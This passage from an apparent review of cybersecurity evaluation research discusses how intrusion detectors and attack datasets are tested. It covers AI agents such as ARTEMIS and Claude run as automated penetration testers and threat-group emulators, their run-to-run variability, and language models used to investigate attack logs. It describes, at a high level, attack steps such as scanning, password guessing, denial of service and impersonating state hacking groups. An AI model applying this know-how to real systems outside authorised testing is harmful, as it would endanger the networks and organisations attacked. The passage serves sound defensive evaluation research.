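ThreaTrace found everything, but it raised 88,235 false alarms alongside 20 real ones, too many for anyone to check. Orthrus missed attack A entirely and found only four of the 44 items in attack B (9 per cent). It may still have been the most useful detector for attack B, because it produced only 11 alerts and an analyst who checked them all would have discovered the attack.

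The cautious labels probably raised the false alarm count slightly. Cai and colleagues marked only items that took part directly in the attack, so when a detector flagged something the attack had affected indirectly, that counted as a false alarm. But this can hardly explain tens of thousands of mistakes.

Cai and colleagues suspect that the benign training data did not cover enough of what the machines normally do. That supports the doubts about Aurora's earlier test, since a more difficult attack would not by itself make a harmless document look suspicious. But FLASH raised about ten times as many false alarms in one data set as in the other, even though both had the same benign activity. Something else must have contributed, possibly the detectors' settings, which the researchers left at their defaults instead of adjusting them to the new data.

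The low detection rate in Aurora's test is therefore evidence that these detectors, with that much training, did badly on Aurora's data, but it is not good evidence that detectors fail against modern attacks in general. This matters to a firm choosing a detector, because more training data is much easier to obtain than a new detection method.

### Training detectors and defending agents

Labelled recordings are also useful for training. An anomaly detector needs a period of only benign activity, and *LMDG* provides almost two weeks of it before the first attack. A detector that learns from examples of attacks also needs labelled attacks, and it should be tested on different ones because it may have memorised those in the training data. *LMDG* contains versions and repetitions of the same scenarios, so if a researcher trains a detector on one run of a scenario and tests it on another, a high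 score may only mean that the detector recognises that scenario.

The exact proportion of attack events also makes a big difference. Mabrouk and colleagues describe their share of under 1 per cent as realistic. In Axelsson's example, attacks made up far less than 1 per cent of events, and a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent was right in only 2 per cent of its alarms. If 1 per cent of events were attacks, the same detector would be right in about 91 per cent. If real attacks were as rare as in Axelsson's example, a firm that tested the detector on data with 1 per cent attacks would greatly overestimate how often its alarms were right.

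Recordings are less suitable for training an agent that responds to attacks. The attacker's moves in a recording are fixed, so switching off a machine cannot change what happens next. The learned defenders in the Swedish experiment therefore trained in a simulator, on two million examples of an action and its result. The attackers, starting points and network layouts varied so that the defenders would not learn to handle only one attack.

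Recordings from the test network can still show whether the simulator was realistic. One of the learned defenders had trained with a false positive rate of 1 per cent for each attack step in its model. When the researchers recorded the real test network with no attacker present, the average rate per check was 1.7 per cent without artificial users and 3.3 per cent with them. The system checked for alerts every 30 seconds, or 240 times in two hours, so a given attack step would falsely appear about eight times per recording when users were active. Even the defender trained with false alarms had therefore seen fewer of them than it would face on the test network.

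### Testing language models that investigate attacks

When a detector flags an event, someone has to work out what it means. Security staff increasingly ask language models for help, and labelled attack data make it possible to check the answers. Landauer and colleagues gave ChatGPT 5.2 the logs from the 198 attack steps that had produced them. For each step, the model had to rank the ten most likely ATT&CK techniques, judge how certain it was that the logs came from an attack, and briefly explain its reasoning.

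The researchers gave it at most ten randomly selected lines from each log file and repeated every test five times with new lines. They then ranked the steps by how well the model had done and divided them into thirds:

- In the best third, a correct technique was almost always in first or second place.
- In the middle third, one generally appeared somewhere in the top ten.
- In the worst third, the model hardly ever named a correct technique.

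In one case the model linked a web request to a program the web server started shortly afterwards and to a warning from the application involved. It correctly flagged a possible break-in through the website. An analyst would have to combine the same clues from three logs.

The model did best on steps that had also set off the ordinary detectors. Six of the ten steps with a high-severity alert were in the best third, compared with 43 of the 155 steps with no alert of low severity or higher. The 43 are more interesting to a defender because they suggest that a model could explain some activity that the standard rules don't flag. But someone or something would first have to select those logs for the model, as the researchers did in this trial.

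The scoring was generous, because an answer counted as correct if any of its ten suggestions matched any of the step's labels, and one step had 13 labels. The model also had help from the logs. Some of the entries that Landauer and colleagues print contain the name of an ATT&CK technique, which the logging software had added automatically. These tags are not always right, and a real security team might have them too, so using them was fair. But the model was not always working out the technique from the attacker's behaviour alone.

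The trial is weakest as a test of whether the model can tell an attack from ordinary work. The model was told that the logs came from the execution of an attack technique, then asked how certain it was that they showed an attack. The trial also included no logs from ordinary users, so a model that always answered "attack" would have been right every time. A fairer test would leave out the hint and include logs from administrators doing similar things for legitimate reasons.

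Landauer and colleagues also showed the model each step separately, which probably made some steps harder to identify. They suggest giving the model the earlier steps too, which their data set would allow because its steps form complete attacks.

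## Reproducibility: the case for agents over manual red teaming

Researchers often give reproducibility as a reason to let software carry out attacks instead of people. Sen and colleagues, for example, write that manual red teaming has trouble with consistency and scale, and they offer automation as the remedy. The full argument runs as follows:

1. Human red teams attack differently each time, and their work is slow and expensive to scale up.
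2. An attacking agent repeats the same steps whenever someone runs it.
3. If every detector faces the same attack, researchers can compare the detectors' scores.

Most of these claims about agents are partly true, but the best evidence that software repeats its steps comes from scripts, which make no choices during the attack. If all the claims are fully true, anyone who wants test data should prefer an agent.

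### Three meanings of reproducibility

Suppose a tester attacks a copy of an office network and the detector misses the theft of the payroll. That result could be checked in three ways. The tester might repeat the run the next day and get the same result. Another team might get it after rebuilding the network and the attack from the published files. Or a test on an independently built hospital network might show that the detector misses such thefts there too.

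According to *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) by ACM, a society of computing researchers, a result is *reproduced* if another team obtains it with the original team's materials, and *replicated* if that team uses its own. The terms are easy to confuse, and ACM used them the other way round until that year. Wang and colleagues call a data set "reproducible" if others can run its attacks again.

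Automation clearly helps people repeat and rebuild attacks, because a file of instructions is easier to share than a red team's skill. It does less to show that a finding holds in other environments. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, the generated steps were less than half as likely to run at the first attempt in Aurora's environment as on the researchers' own network. The threat reports also differed, so the change of network may not be the only cause. Sen and colleagues had more success moving their attacker to a larger standard model of a power grid, which only required setting new target values, but they present this as a demonstration that needs further research.

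### How much human attackers vary

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares the ARTEMIS agent with ten professionals who attacked the same university network. It reports that each person found between 3 and 13 valid flaws, and that together they found 49 different ones. Most participants found the same two, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. The individual scores add up to 69 valid reports, or about 1.4 per flaw, so a university that hired only one of these testers would have learned about a small and rather arbitrary share of its flaws.

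This supports the claim that manual work varies, but only for work like that in the study, where participants could choose among thousands of machines and the scoring rewarded technically difficult finds. People who follow a written attack plan, as in attack emulation, should differ much less. Nobody attacked the network twice, so the study didn't measure how much one person's work varies from week to week.

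The study by Lin and colleagues doesn't show that agents vary less than human testers, either. They report only one run for each of two versions of ARTEMIS, which used different language models. Both versions submitted 11 findings, but 82 per cent of one version's findings were valid, compared with 55 per cent of the other's.

Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional tester. The $18 probably doesn't include supervision. A researcher watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, while a member of the university's IT staff watched the network.

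### Time and cost of writing an attack

Choi and colleagues make a much more dramatic comparison. Their system took an average of 197 seconds and $0.35 to write and repair a playbook. MITRE's library of evaluation scenarios, which experts write by hand, published 14 scenarios in six years, or one every 5.1 months. Taken literally, this makes the software about 68,000 times as fast, but the two figures measure different things:

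- The 197 seconds cover only writing and repairing the playbook. With preparation and the attack itself, the average was 1,395 seconds, or about 23 minutes.
- A person had already built the test network, installed what each attack needed and written a description of it for the model. The $0.35 pays only for the model's tokens.
- Fourteen scenarios in six years is a rate of publication. It doesn't show how many hours anyone spent writing them.
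- The generated playbooks left out nearly half of the techniques in the threat reports, and Choi and colleagues did not measure the expert scenarios in the same way.

Choi and colleagues found no earlier study of this kind of emulation that reports how long an expert takes to write a playbook. A fair test would give an expert and the system the same report and network, then compare the time each takes and the quality of the results. If the expert needed one eight-hour day for a playbook of similar quality, the system would still be about 20 times as fast. The time saved is therefore probably large, but nobody has measured it.

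### The same attacks in a simulated and a physical power grid

Sen and colleagues ran the same Caldera attacks in two versions of a small smart grid, a power grid whose equipment sends measurements and receives commands over a computer network. One version was a physical laboratory. In the other, one program calculated the flow of power and others stood in for the control devices. These programs exchanged real network packets, so the researchers could record traffic in both versions. The study is at most an indirect test of whether automation makes attack data more consistent.

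In each version, a control station sent orders to remote units that managed the power equipment. The researchers recorded a normal run and three attacks. One copied a list of files, another altered the control station's orders, and a denial-of-service attack cut the network connections of the compromised machines. The final step of each attack came after ten minutes. The researchers give packet counts for the normal run and two of the attacks:

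| Packets | Laboratory: normal | Laboratory: altered orders | Laboratory: denial of service | Simulation: normal | Simulation: altered orders | Simulation: denial of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control messages | 510 | 542 | 280 | 956 | 1,008 | 500 |
| Remote login | 811 | 2,743 | 1,744 | 0 | 926 | 818 |
| Address lookup | 20 | 144 | 164 | 452 | 614 | 429 |
| Other | 168 | 148 | 17 | 23 | 40 | 45 |
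| All | 1,509 | 3,577 | 2,205 | 1,431 | 2,588 | 1,792 |

The denial-of-service attack had a similar effect in both versions. It cut control messages by 48 per cent in the simulation, from 956 to 500, and by 45 per cent in the laboratory, from 510 to 280. The power measurements also agreed, because in both versions the local generators stopped receiving orders and no longer balanced the demand.

The rest of the traffic differed much more. Remote logins made up 54 per cent of the packets in the normal laboratory run and none in the simulated one. Somebody had to log in to the laboratory's control devices to start them by hand, over the same connection that the researchers were recording. The attacker also used remote logins to guess passwords, so the start-up traffic partly hid the attack. The laboratory's network switch added its own packets in only some scenarios. The devices had also exchanged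 some messages before the recording began, so the laboratory data were incomplete.

The study compares two environments and provides no evidence about human attackers, because Caldera attacked both grids. The only manual work that caused noise was starting the equipment, and a start-up script or a separate connection would have removed much of that noise from the laboratory recordings. A human attacker in the simulated grid would have had the same clean background as Caldera. The study is therefore a good argument for automating the network.

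Sen and colleagues conclude that the simulation gave more consistent data between runs, but they report only one count for each scenario, without the spread over repeated runs. They show that traffic was steadier over time in the simulation, but that doesn't establish consistency between runs. Without the spread, some of the numbers are hard to interpret. If starting the laboratory devices always took 811 login packets, the attack that altered orders produced about 1,930 more in the laboratory, compared with 926 in the simulation. The denial-of-service attack produced about 930 more, compared with 818. Either the first attack behaved differently on physical equipment or the start-up needed more logins that day, and a few more runs of each scenario could have shown which.

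### How closely a script repeats itself

In *Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments*, Uetz, Hemminghaus and colleagues (2021) measured how much results varied between runs. They built SOCBED, an imitation company network that runs on one ordinary computer, fixed the version of every program, and scripted both the attack and the simulated staff. The nine-step attack began with a break-in at the company's web server and ended with a hidden program that would let the attacker return.

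The researchers ran this attack 40 times, ten for each combination of two notebook computers and two logging configurations. With standard Windows logging, the detectors detected four steps in each of the 20 runs. With more detailed logging, they detected six in each of the 20. This is strong evidence that a team can repeat a scripted attack, but weaker evidence that others can rebuild it, because the same team set up both computers. Still, the files are public, and the second computer ran a different operating system.

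The recordings still differed in detail. The attack on the web server set off about 124 alerts, with small differences between runs. Opening a malicious attachment set off 5.7 alerts on average on one computer and 5.9 on the other. Further runs confirmed the difference between the two computers, and Uetz and colleagues suspect the traffic detector missed a few packets when a computer was busy. The ordinary Windows logs varied more, even though every run started from the same saved state. Operating systems do background work at times that no attack script controls.

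An identical attack therefore doesn't produce identical data. Here, a researcher would get the same score each time by counting detected steps, but not by counting alerts.

### How much language models vary

SOCBED's attack was repeatable because the script made no decisions. A planner such as Bounty Hunter can also repeat its choices if the user fixes the random seed. A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, and a different word early in an attack can lead to a different next step.

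*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* measured this in March 2026 by running each of four models 100 times with the same instructions, surrounding software and target. The target was one server with three deliberately vulnerable services, and a run succeeded fully if the model broke into all three. The study also counted how many different sequences of attack phases each model produced.

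| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | Different sequences in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (14 billion parameters) | 25 | 69 |

GPT-4o-mini almost never repeated a sequence of attack phases, and its 56 successful runs all followed different ones. Gemini usually succeeded, and its successful runs also followed many different sequences. The phases were broad, such as "attack the website", so two runs with the same sequence could still have differed in detail. The surrounding software also moved a model to the next phase when it got stuck, so these counts don't show how the models would behave on their own.

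Claude's count of sequences isn't comparable with the others. The researcher mistakenly ran Claude at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. An overload of Anthropic's servers also cut 39 of its runs short, and many of these looked alike because they ended almost immediately.

Lowering the temperature reduces this variation but does not reliably remove it. According to Anthropic's documentation, its models are not fully deterministic even at a temperature of zero. Even a small chance of variation at each decision means that two runs of a long attack will almost always differ somewhere. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows that if a run contains *L* random decisions, and each has a probability of at most *κ* of coming out the same way twice, the probability that two runs agree throughout is at most *κᴸ*. With *κ* = 0.99, two runs of 100 decisions agree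 at most 37 per cent of the time, and two runs of 500 decisions agree less than 1 per cent of the time.

Earlier researchers had noticed the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Getting pwn'd by AI* (2023), GPT-3.5 chose different steps and found different flaws from run to run, and the results converged only in longer runs or when the researchers combined several runs. *AutoPenBench* (2024) ran GPT-4o ten times on each of two tasks, with settings meant to minimise randomness. It always solved the easier task, but took between 2 and 14 steps to get into the target. It solved the harder task in four of the ten runs. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) points out that running an agent repeatedly costs more and could reveal a test meant to be secret.

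Newer models succeed more often, but the results of many still vary from one attempt to the next. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, according to AISI. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's average success rate in a set of multi-step scenarios was 59 per cent, up from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 shorter challenges at least once, which is an easier standard than solving them every time.

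A perfect success rate can also hide differences between runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides an agent's consistency into three parts: whether it succeeds each time, takes a similar path, and uses similar amounts of time and money. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, but its median run cost more than three times as much as its fastest. The path matters most for someone making test data, because that is what detectors analyze.

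Researchers have begun to measure paths directly. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) describes a score from the attacking system PTFusion that compares an agent's reasoning across several runs of the same scenario. It lines up the reasoning sequences, even if one run took longer over some stage, then measures the remaining distance between them. A score near 1 means the agent reasoned much the same way each time. Similar reasoning could still leave different traces in the logs, so a score based on the recorded events would be more useful for test data.

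### Making an agent's attacks repeatable

The simplest remedy is to let the model attack once, save its steps as a playbook, and replay the playbook with a tool such as AttackMate. The replay should be about as repeatable as SOCBED's script. But a playbook can't adapt, so a researcher can't use it to study how an attacker responds to a defence.

The same remedy works for human attackers. When an experiment depends on human behaviour, Uetz and colleagues recommend recording the attacker's actions and replaying them with a script. Once an attack is recorded, it matters little for reproducibility whether a person or an agent devised it. The agent's remaining advantage is that it can probably supply many attacks for less money.

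A team may also be unable to rerun the agent itself, because most leading models run on their developers' computers, and a developer can change or withdraw a model. For example, the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview that attacked The Last Ones had the same name, so anyone who recorded only the name could not tell which version they had tested.

Even an unchanged model can give unstable results when its provider's servers are overloaded. As more requests to Anthropic's overloaded servers failed, Claude's success rate at breaking into the website fell from 84 per cent in its first 50 runs to 54 per cent in the next 50. An early draft of the study mistook the failed requests for refusals by the model. The published version recommends recording provider errors separately from the model's decisions.

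Recording the exact version of a model helps only while the developer still offers it. If the weights are downloadable, a team can keep its own copy and continue using it. The Qwen model in the 400-run study ran on the researcher's own equipment, so Anthropic's overload could not affect it. Models with downloadable weights tend to be weaker attackers, though, as Kimi K3 was on The Last Ones. Their output can also still vary randomly between runs, even when the weights are the same.

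To measure the agent, testers have to run it many times and report the spread, because replaying one saved attack doesn't help. The 400-run study recommends at least 30 runs for each model and target. For a success rate near one half, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way with 30 runs and about 10 with 100. Thirty runs are cheap on a single server, but on Zero Energy they would cost about $5,000 and take 19 days on one copy of the network, at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and time. AISI usually makes about ten runs of The Last Ones and plots the lowest and highest results alongside the average, so readers can at least see how far the runs differed.

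*Agentic Security* recommends having the model make fewer random decisions. Fixed rules can sort the input before the model sees it, a limit on turns leaves less room for runs to diverge, and a required answer format keeps changes in wording from affecting later steps. Two runs may then produce closely matching reports, but different paths can lead to the same report, so developers should state whether they offer reproducible reports or reproducible attacks. Reproducible reports may be enough for a firm that only wants a list of flaws, but someone testing a detector needs the attacks themselves to match.

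### Whether repeated attacks make detectors comparable

In SOCBED's experiment, the researchers repeated the same attack and changed only the logging configuration between the two sets of runs, so they could conclude that the more detailed logs raised the number of detected steps from four to six. If the attacker had also changed its route, they would have needed many more runs to separate the two effects.

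Researchers can also compare detectors without repeating an attack, by running every detector on the same recording. This works whether a person or a program carried out the attack. They need a repeatable attack when the recording no longer suits the comparison, for example because a new detector reads a log that nobody saved or because the office has changed its operating system. The strongest case for repeatable attacks is therefore that researchers can make new recordings under controlled conditions.

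Comparable scores may still be misleading. SOCBED's attack always began 15 minutes after the machines started, with three minutes between steps. This did no harm in the original experiment, because the detectors used fixed rules. But a detector trained on such recordings could learn the timing and score very well without learning anything about attacks. Other detectors trained on the same data could do the same, and comparing their scores would not reveal the problem. Wang and colleagues therefore want data sets to be diverse as well as reproducible, and warn that a few similar data sets can bias results.

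An experiment can include variation and still be repeatable if the researcher controls the variation. In SOCBED, each simulated employee has a different random seed, so the employees behave differently from one another but each does the same things in every run. Bounty Hunter can vary an attack in the same way if the researcher uses a new seed for each route and records the seeds. A language model's attacks vary by default, so a researcher can save the different attacks as playbooks, train a detector on some and test it on the rest.

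## Fidelity: how far results from a test network carry over

An attack that runs the same way every time can still be a poor guide to what would happen in a real office. How good a guide it is depends on fidelity, which involves three separate questions:

- Is the target like a real network?
- Is the benign activity like real use?
- Does the attacker behave like a real one?

A test network can match the real one closely in some respects and poorly in others. Suppose a firm copies its office network exactly, down to the payroll server's missing updates, but nobody works on the copy. An attack that succeeds there would probably succeed in the office too, so the copy is useful for finding ways in. The firm can't use it to measure how many false alarms a detector would raise, because there is no ordinary work that the detector could wrongly flag as an attack.

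### A data set that gives the same wrong answer every time

Edge-IIoTset is a popular public data set for testing detectors on industrial equipment. Its makers recorded it on a physical test network with real sensors, and detectors tested on it usually score above 99 per cent. *Provenance, Not Behaviour* (Galal, 2026) found that a detector can get a perfect score on it without learning anything about attacks.

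Each row of the data describes some traffic, with a zero in any column that doesn't apply. The makers processed the normal and attack traffic separately, and the zero appears as "0" in the normal rows and "0.0" in the attack rows. The instructions supplied with the data are to treat seven columns as categories, so "0" and "0.0" become different categories. In four of those columns, this difference alone separates every attack from all the normal traffic.

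Galal followed the instructions and trained six standard models. Five classified every row correctly in every round of testing, and the sixth was right 99.998 per cent of the time. After Galal wrote all the zeros the same way and made some other corrections, the models scored between 0.70 and 0.95 on macro-F1, a measure on which 1 is perfect. Naive Bayes scored lowest. Galal had included this very simple method as a check, because if even it makes no mistakes, the data probably reveal the answers.

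Any team that downloads the data and follows the instructions can reproduce the perfect scores. The recordings are sound and the labels are correct. The fault is easy to miss because software that reads the columns as numbers turns "0.0" into "0" before anyone looks at them. Galal tested standard models, not the published detectors, so some of the published scores may be unaffected. But the four common ways of encoding categories all leak the answer equally.

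### Is the target like a real network?

People who emulate a known attacker first have to build something to attack, and the published evidence rarely tells them exactly what. Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *AutoSUT*, measured how much of the target could be worked out from ATT&CK's machine-readable records, which cover techniques, groups, attackers' software and 52 campaigns. ("SUT" stands for "system under test", meaning the target.)

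| What a builder wants to know | What the records supply |
|---|---|
| Operating system | Evidence for 44 of 52 campaigns, but only 22 point to a single family such as Windows |
| Special requirements of a technique | Nothing for any of 691 techniques |
| Software versions | A version for 2.4% of 784 programs, and these are the attackers' programs |
| Flaw that the attackers used | At least one named flaw for 5 of 52 campaigns, even after a search of the written descriptions |

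Barbieri and colleagues then drew up targets for 20 campaigns, with 139 parts in total. The records determined 34, and the researchers' software filled in another 23 from incomplete clues. People had to decide the remaining 82 (59 per cent), including the network layout and all the files for the attacker to find.

These decisions can lead to very different targets. In two further tests, Barbieri and colleagues kept everything that the evidence specified but replaced one server program with another whose code was written separately. The same attack steps worked on both versions. Two laboratories could therefore emulate the same attack faithfully on different targets. The two programs would probably write different logs, so a detector might catch the attack in one laboratory and miss it in the other, although the researchers didn't test any detectors.

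*AutoSUT* covers only what ATT&CK stores in a structured form, and the original threat reports may contain more detail. But even with the long Korean reports, Choi and colleagues needed a person to describe the test network.

The study's finding that most techniques need more than a container is less certain, because it depends on a default assumption. Containers are cheaper than full virtual machines because they share one operating system. Barbieri and colleagues classify only 19 of the 691 techniques (2.7 per cent) as suitable for containers. However, 465 techniques matched none of their rules, and they assigned all of these to virtual machines by default. If all 465 worked in a container, the share would be 70 per cent.

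Barbieri and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes an emulated attack state which parts of the target were based on evidence and which its builders chose. This would take little effort and would help readers judge whether a result might apply to their own network.

#### Protection switched off and knowledge supplied

Builders also deliberately make their targets unrealistic. Antivirus software was off when Bounty Hunter took over its small Windows network and when Choi and colleagues ran their generated playbooks. Working antivirus software would probably have stopped some of those steps, so the success rates are likely higher than they would be on a protected network.

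Switching off protection makes more sense when the aim is to produce test data. A blocked attack leaves little to record, and a detector is most useful for attacks that the other protections miss. The recordings then represent only intruders who have got past those protections, so a firm shouldn't use them to estimate how often intruders get past.

Prior knowledge of the target can distort results for both the attacker and the detector. An attacker who already knows where the payroll is will succeed more often than a stranger and so look more capable. A stranger has to look around, try passwords that don't work and connect to the wrong machines, and these mistakes are often what sets off an alarm. A detector tested only against well-informed attackers might therefore look worse than it would be on the real network.

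### Is the benign activity like real use?

Researchers have criticised the ordinary activity in public attack data for almost as long as the data have existed. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh examined DARPA's 1998 and 1999 evaluations, which imitated an Air Force base. He thought some of the methods might have biased the results. He also objected that the evaluators had published little about how they validated their test data, so other researchers had no good way to tell whether the traffic resembled a real base's.

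*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratories Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) compared the simulated traffic with real traffic from a university department's server. It found signs that a detector could catch new attacks through quirks of the simulation. One quirk involved the time-to-live value, a counter in each packet that falls by one at every router. According to KDnuggets (2007), the attack packets had values of 126 or 253, while almost all the benign ones had 127 or 254. A rule that flagged 126 and 253 would have found the attacks without examining what they did, but would have been useless on another network.

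Detectors pick up such marks because training adjusts them to separate the examples labelled as attacks from the rest, and they can use any consistent difference to do so. If every attack in an office's test data came from one spare laptop, a detector could learn to flag the laptop. It would then score perfectly on a test that used the same laptop but miss a real intruder on another computer.

One check is to train a model on one column at a time, as Galal did, to see whether any column predicts the label by itself. Researchers can also train a detector on one network and test it on another, where the accidental marks should be different. A milder version is to leave one kind of device out of the training data. When Galal did this on a corrected data set, leaving out any one kind of sensor made little difference to most models, but without the device that controls pumps and valves, two of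 the six models did no better than guessing.

#### Activity that is too regular and attacks that are too obvious

Attacks in test data can be too easy for detectors to find even when no single value reveals them. Liu, Inam and colleagues (*What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs*, 2025) examined recordings from later DARPA exercises and two other public collections. They looked for benign processes that repeated at predictable intervals and measured how much of each attack consisted of behaviour that also occurred in the benign training data. They then ran four graph-based detectors on the recordings.

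The artificial background greatly increased the share of benign activity that each of the four detectors classified correctly. Conspicuous attacks also increased the detection rate. Both rates would therefore have been lower on more realistic data.

A made-up example shows how much the background can matter. Suppose scripts produce 90 per cent of the benign events in a recording, always in the same pattern, and the detector never flags them. It wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other benign events, so its overall false positive rate is 0.1 per cent. If the real office has no such repetitive events, the rate there would be 1 per cent. With Axelsson's 100,000 events a day, false alarms would rise from about 100 to about 1,000.

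In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight leading graph-based detectors in one framework and listed nine shortcomings that make the detectors impractical. Several of these concern how researchers run their tests. In *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bilot and Pasquier (2025) explain that researchers carefully tune their own detector but not the ones they compare it with, that results vary widely between identical runs, and that some detectors learn from the test data.

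Bilot and colleagues also tried Velox, a much simpler neural network, which matched the best results on five of seven DARPA data sets. Velox looks at the text of file names, program instructions and network addresses, and flags an event if that kind of event is unexpected given the text. Bilot and Pasquier had not expected this to work so well, and they ask whether the DARPA data are realistic. Complicated detectors may be unnecessary, or the attacks in these recordings may use unusually suspicious names.

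Velox found nothing in Cai and colleagues' test, which favours the second explanation. Tuning might have helped it there, but a good score on the DARPA data did not guarantee a good one elsewhere.

The labels also inflated the scores of earlier detectors. Bilot and Pasquier describe a manual check of the DARPA attacks that found between 41 and 123 malicious items, depending on the data set, where previous studies had labelled thousands. One common labelling method counted everything within two connections of a malicious item as part of the attack, so a detector could get credit for flagging harmless files nearby.

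#### Detectors on real company machines

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five graph-based detectors on data from customers of two security services at a large technology company. Real use was much less predictable than the DARPA recordings. In one DARPA collection, over 96 per cent of processes produced logs in which less than a fifth of the entries were new. On a real machine, this was true of only about 65 per cent of processes, and about 20 per cent produced only new entries.

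The researchers scored the detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random malicious item as more suspicious than a random benign one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. They first staged attacks on two test machines. The table shows the five detectors' average score.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Windows test machine | Windows test machine | 87% |
| A real user's Windows machine | Windows test machine | 60% |
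| Linux test machine | Windows test machine | 49% |
| Linux test machine | Linux test machine | 51% |
| Windows test machine | Linux test machine | 64% |

Xiao and colleagues report that scores dropped by 38 points when detectors trained on Linux were tested on Windows. In the opposite direction, the average score rose by 14 points, which the researchers attribute to the more varied training data from Windows. They conclude that detectors transfer badly between machines, but the results support the narrower conclusion that a detector's score depends heavily on what it learned to treat as normal.

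They also used recordings of two real attacks, one that took over cloud machines to mine cryptocurrency and one that stole information over a long period. The average scores were 61 and 57 per cent, although one detector, NodLink, scored over 90 per cent on both. NodLink had done badly on one of the Aurora attacks, so the ranking of detectors also changes with the data. Despite its high scores, NodLink raised about 39,800 false alarms on a single machine during the first attack.

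This is some of the best evidence on how detectors perform outside a test network, but it covers only two attacks and one company's customers. Xiao and colleagues also found the attacks with a rule-based detector before investigating them by hand. The study therefore excludes any intruder that their rules missed, and it provides little evidence about the quietest attacks.

Language models that investigate alarms have similar trouble with harmless activity. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 51 scenarios, including 15 with no attack. The models explained real attacks fairly accurately but also reported a wide range of benign activity as attacks. The earlier trial with ChatGPT 5.2 could not have revealed this. The study's laboratory recordings are still cleaner than an office's, because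 nobody did anything else on the machines during the attacks.

### Does the attacker behave like a real one?

Defenders who emulate a particular group want an attacker that behaves like it. Balassone and colleagues tested whether a language model could do this in 20 runs on a business network and a military one, with a defending agent in each run. Claude Opus 4.6 played five groups that other researchers have linked to governments: APT28, APT29 and APT44 (Russia), APT41 (China) and Lazarus Group (North Korea). Its instructions, taken from each group's ATT&CK page, described the group's aims, habits and preferred techniques.

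Each group attacked each network twice, once against a defender running on Opus 4.6 and once against a defender running on alias2-mini, the smaller model. The table shows how many machines the attacker fully controlled. Precision is the share of techniques observed on the business network that appear in the group's ATT&CK profile.

| Group | Business, Opus 4.6 defending | Business, alias2-mini defending | Military, Opus 4.6 defending | Military, alias2-mini defending | Precision |
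|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 71% |
| APT29 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| APT41 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 64% |
| APT44 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 60% |
| Lazarus Group | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 55% |

Two runs make the split between ten compromised business runs and ten defended or stalemated military runs slightly less clean. In one, APT44 took two business machines and got no further than the firewalls. The researchers counted this as a compromise, although it doesn't meet their rule for one. In the other, APT44 took two military machines, but the researchers counted the run as defended because the defender's session had already ended.

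The layout of the networks explains most of the difference. The business network let an intruder move easily from one machine to another, and its builders had left preset passwords on some equipment. The military network kept its sections apart. In one of the military runs counted as defended, the defending agent never detected the attacker.

#### Why precision is weak evidence

The researchers used the same ATT&CK pages to instruct the attacker and to score it, so precision of 55 to 80 per cent shows mainly that the model followed its instructions, rather than that it produced a good imitation. All 20 attackers ran with a profile, so it is also unclear how well an ordinary attack without one would have scored.

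All 20 runs began by scanning the network, looking for services and guessing passwords, and all five groups' profiles include these techniques. An attacker that used only these techniques would therefore have a precision of 100 per cent for every group.

Precision also ignores the documented techniques that an agent never uses. If a gang has 40 documented techniques and an agent imitating it uses ten, eight of which are on the list, the agent's precision is 80 per cent, but it has reproduced only a fifth of the gang's techniques. Balassone and colleagues report that their agents used between 4 and 34 per cent of the documented techniques that the networks allowed. They write that the agents' traces bear "little resemblance" to the profiles.

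A catalogue label also leaves out much of the information a detector uses. Two intruders who both extract passwords from a machine get the same label, even if one uses a well-known program by day and the other writes a new one and works slowly at night. Several of the five groups are known for hiding their activity. The agents mostly made no effort to hide theirs, and in some military runs they made tens of thousands of password guesses. They also didn't write their own malware or remove their traces. A detector that catches the agents' conspicuous attacks might therefore still miss the real group.

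#### The claim about attribution

Investigators often try to identify an attacker by comparing the techniques used with those of known groups. Balassone and colleagues argue that agents undermine this method. They suggest that anyone with access to a model could now pass for a government's hackers, and that attacks by agents look alike whichever group the agents imitate.

Their evidence that the attackers behaved alike is better. Besides the identical opening steps, the attackers in eight of the ten business runs took over the defenders' own system for managing machines, a step that isn't in any group's profile. But all the attackers used the same model and one company's software, and another model might behave differently. Human intruders also often begin with scanning and password guessing.

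The evidence that agents can impersonate real groups is weak, because no investigator tried to identify the attackers from the recordings. A real investigation would also consider the malware, the servers the attackers used and their choice of victims. A better test would ask analysts to distinguish recordings of agents from recordings of real groups. The "collapse" of attribution in the paper's title is a prediction until someone runs such a test.

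Seven of the eleven authors work for Alias Robotics, which builds the software that ran the agents, and another works for the company that supplied the networks. The paper declares no competing interests, but a company that sells such agents benefits if people believe the agents can imitate governments. This is a good reason for other researchers to repeat the experiment with different software.

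The similarity between the runs matters for test data whether or not the claim about attribution is right. A data set of attacks labeled with the names of five groups would look varied, but a detector trained on it might mostly learn patterns typical of Claude Opus 4.6.

### The case for testing known techniques anyway

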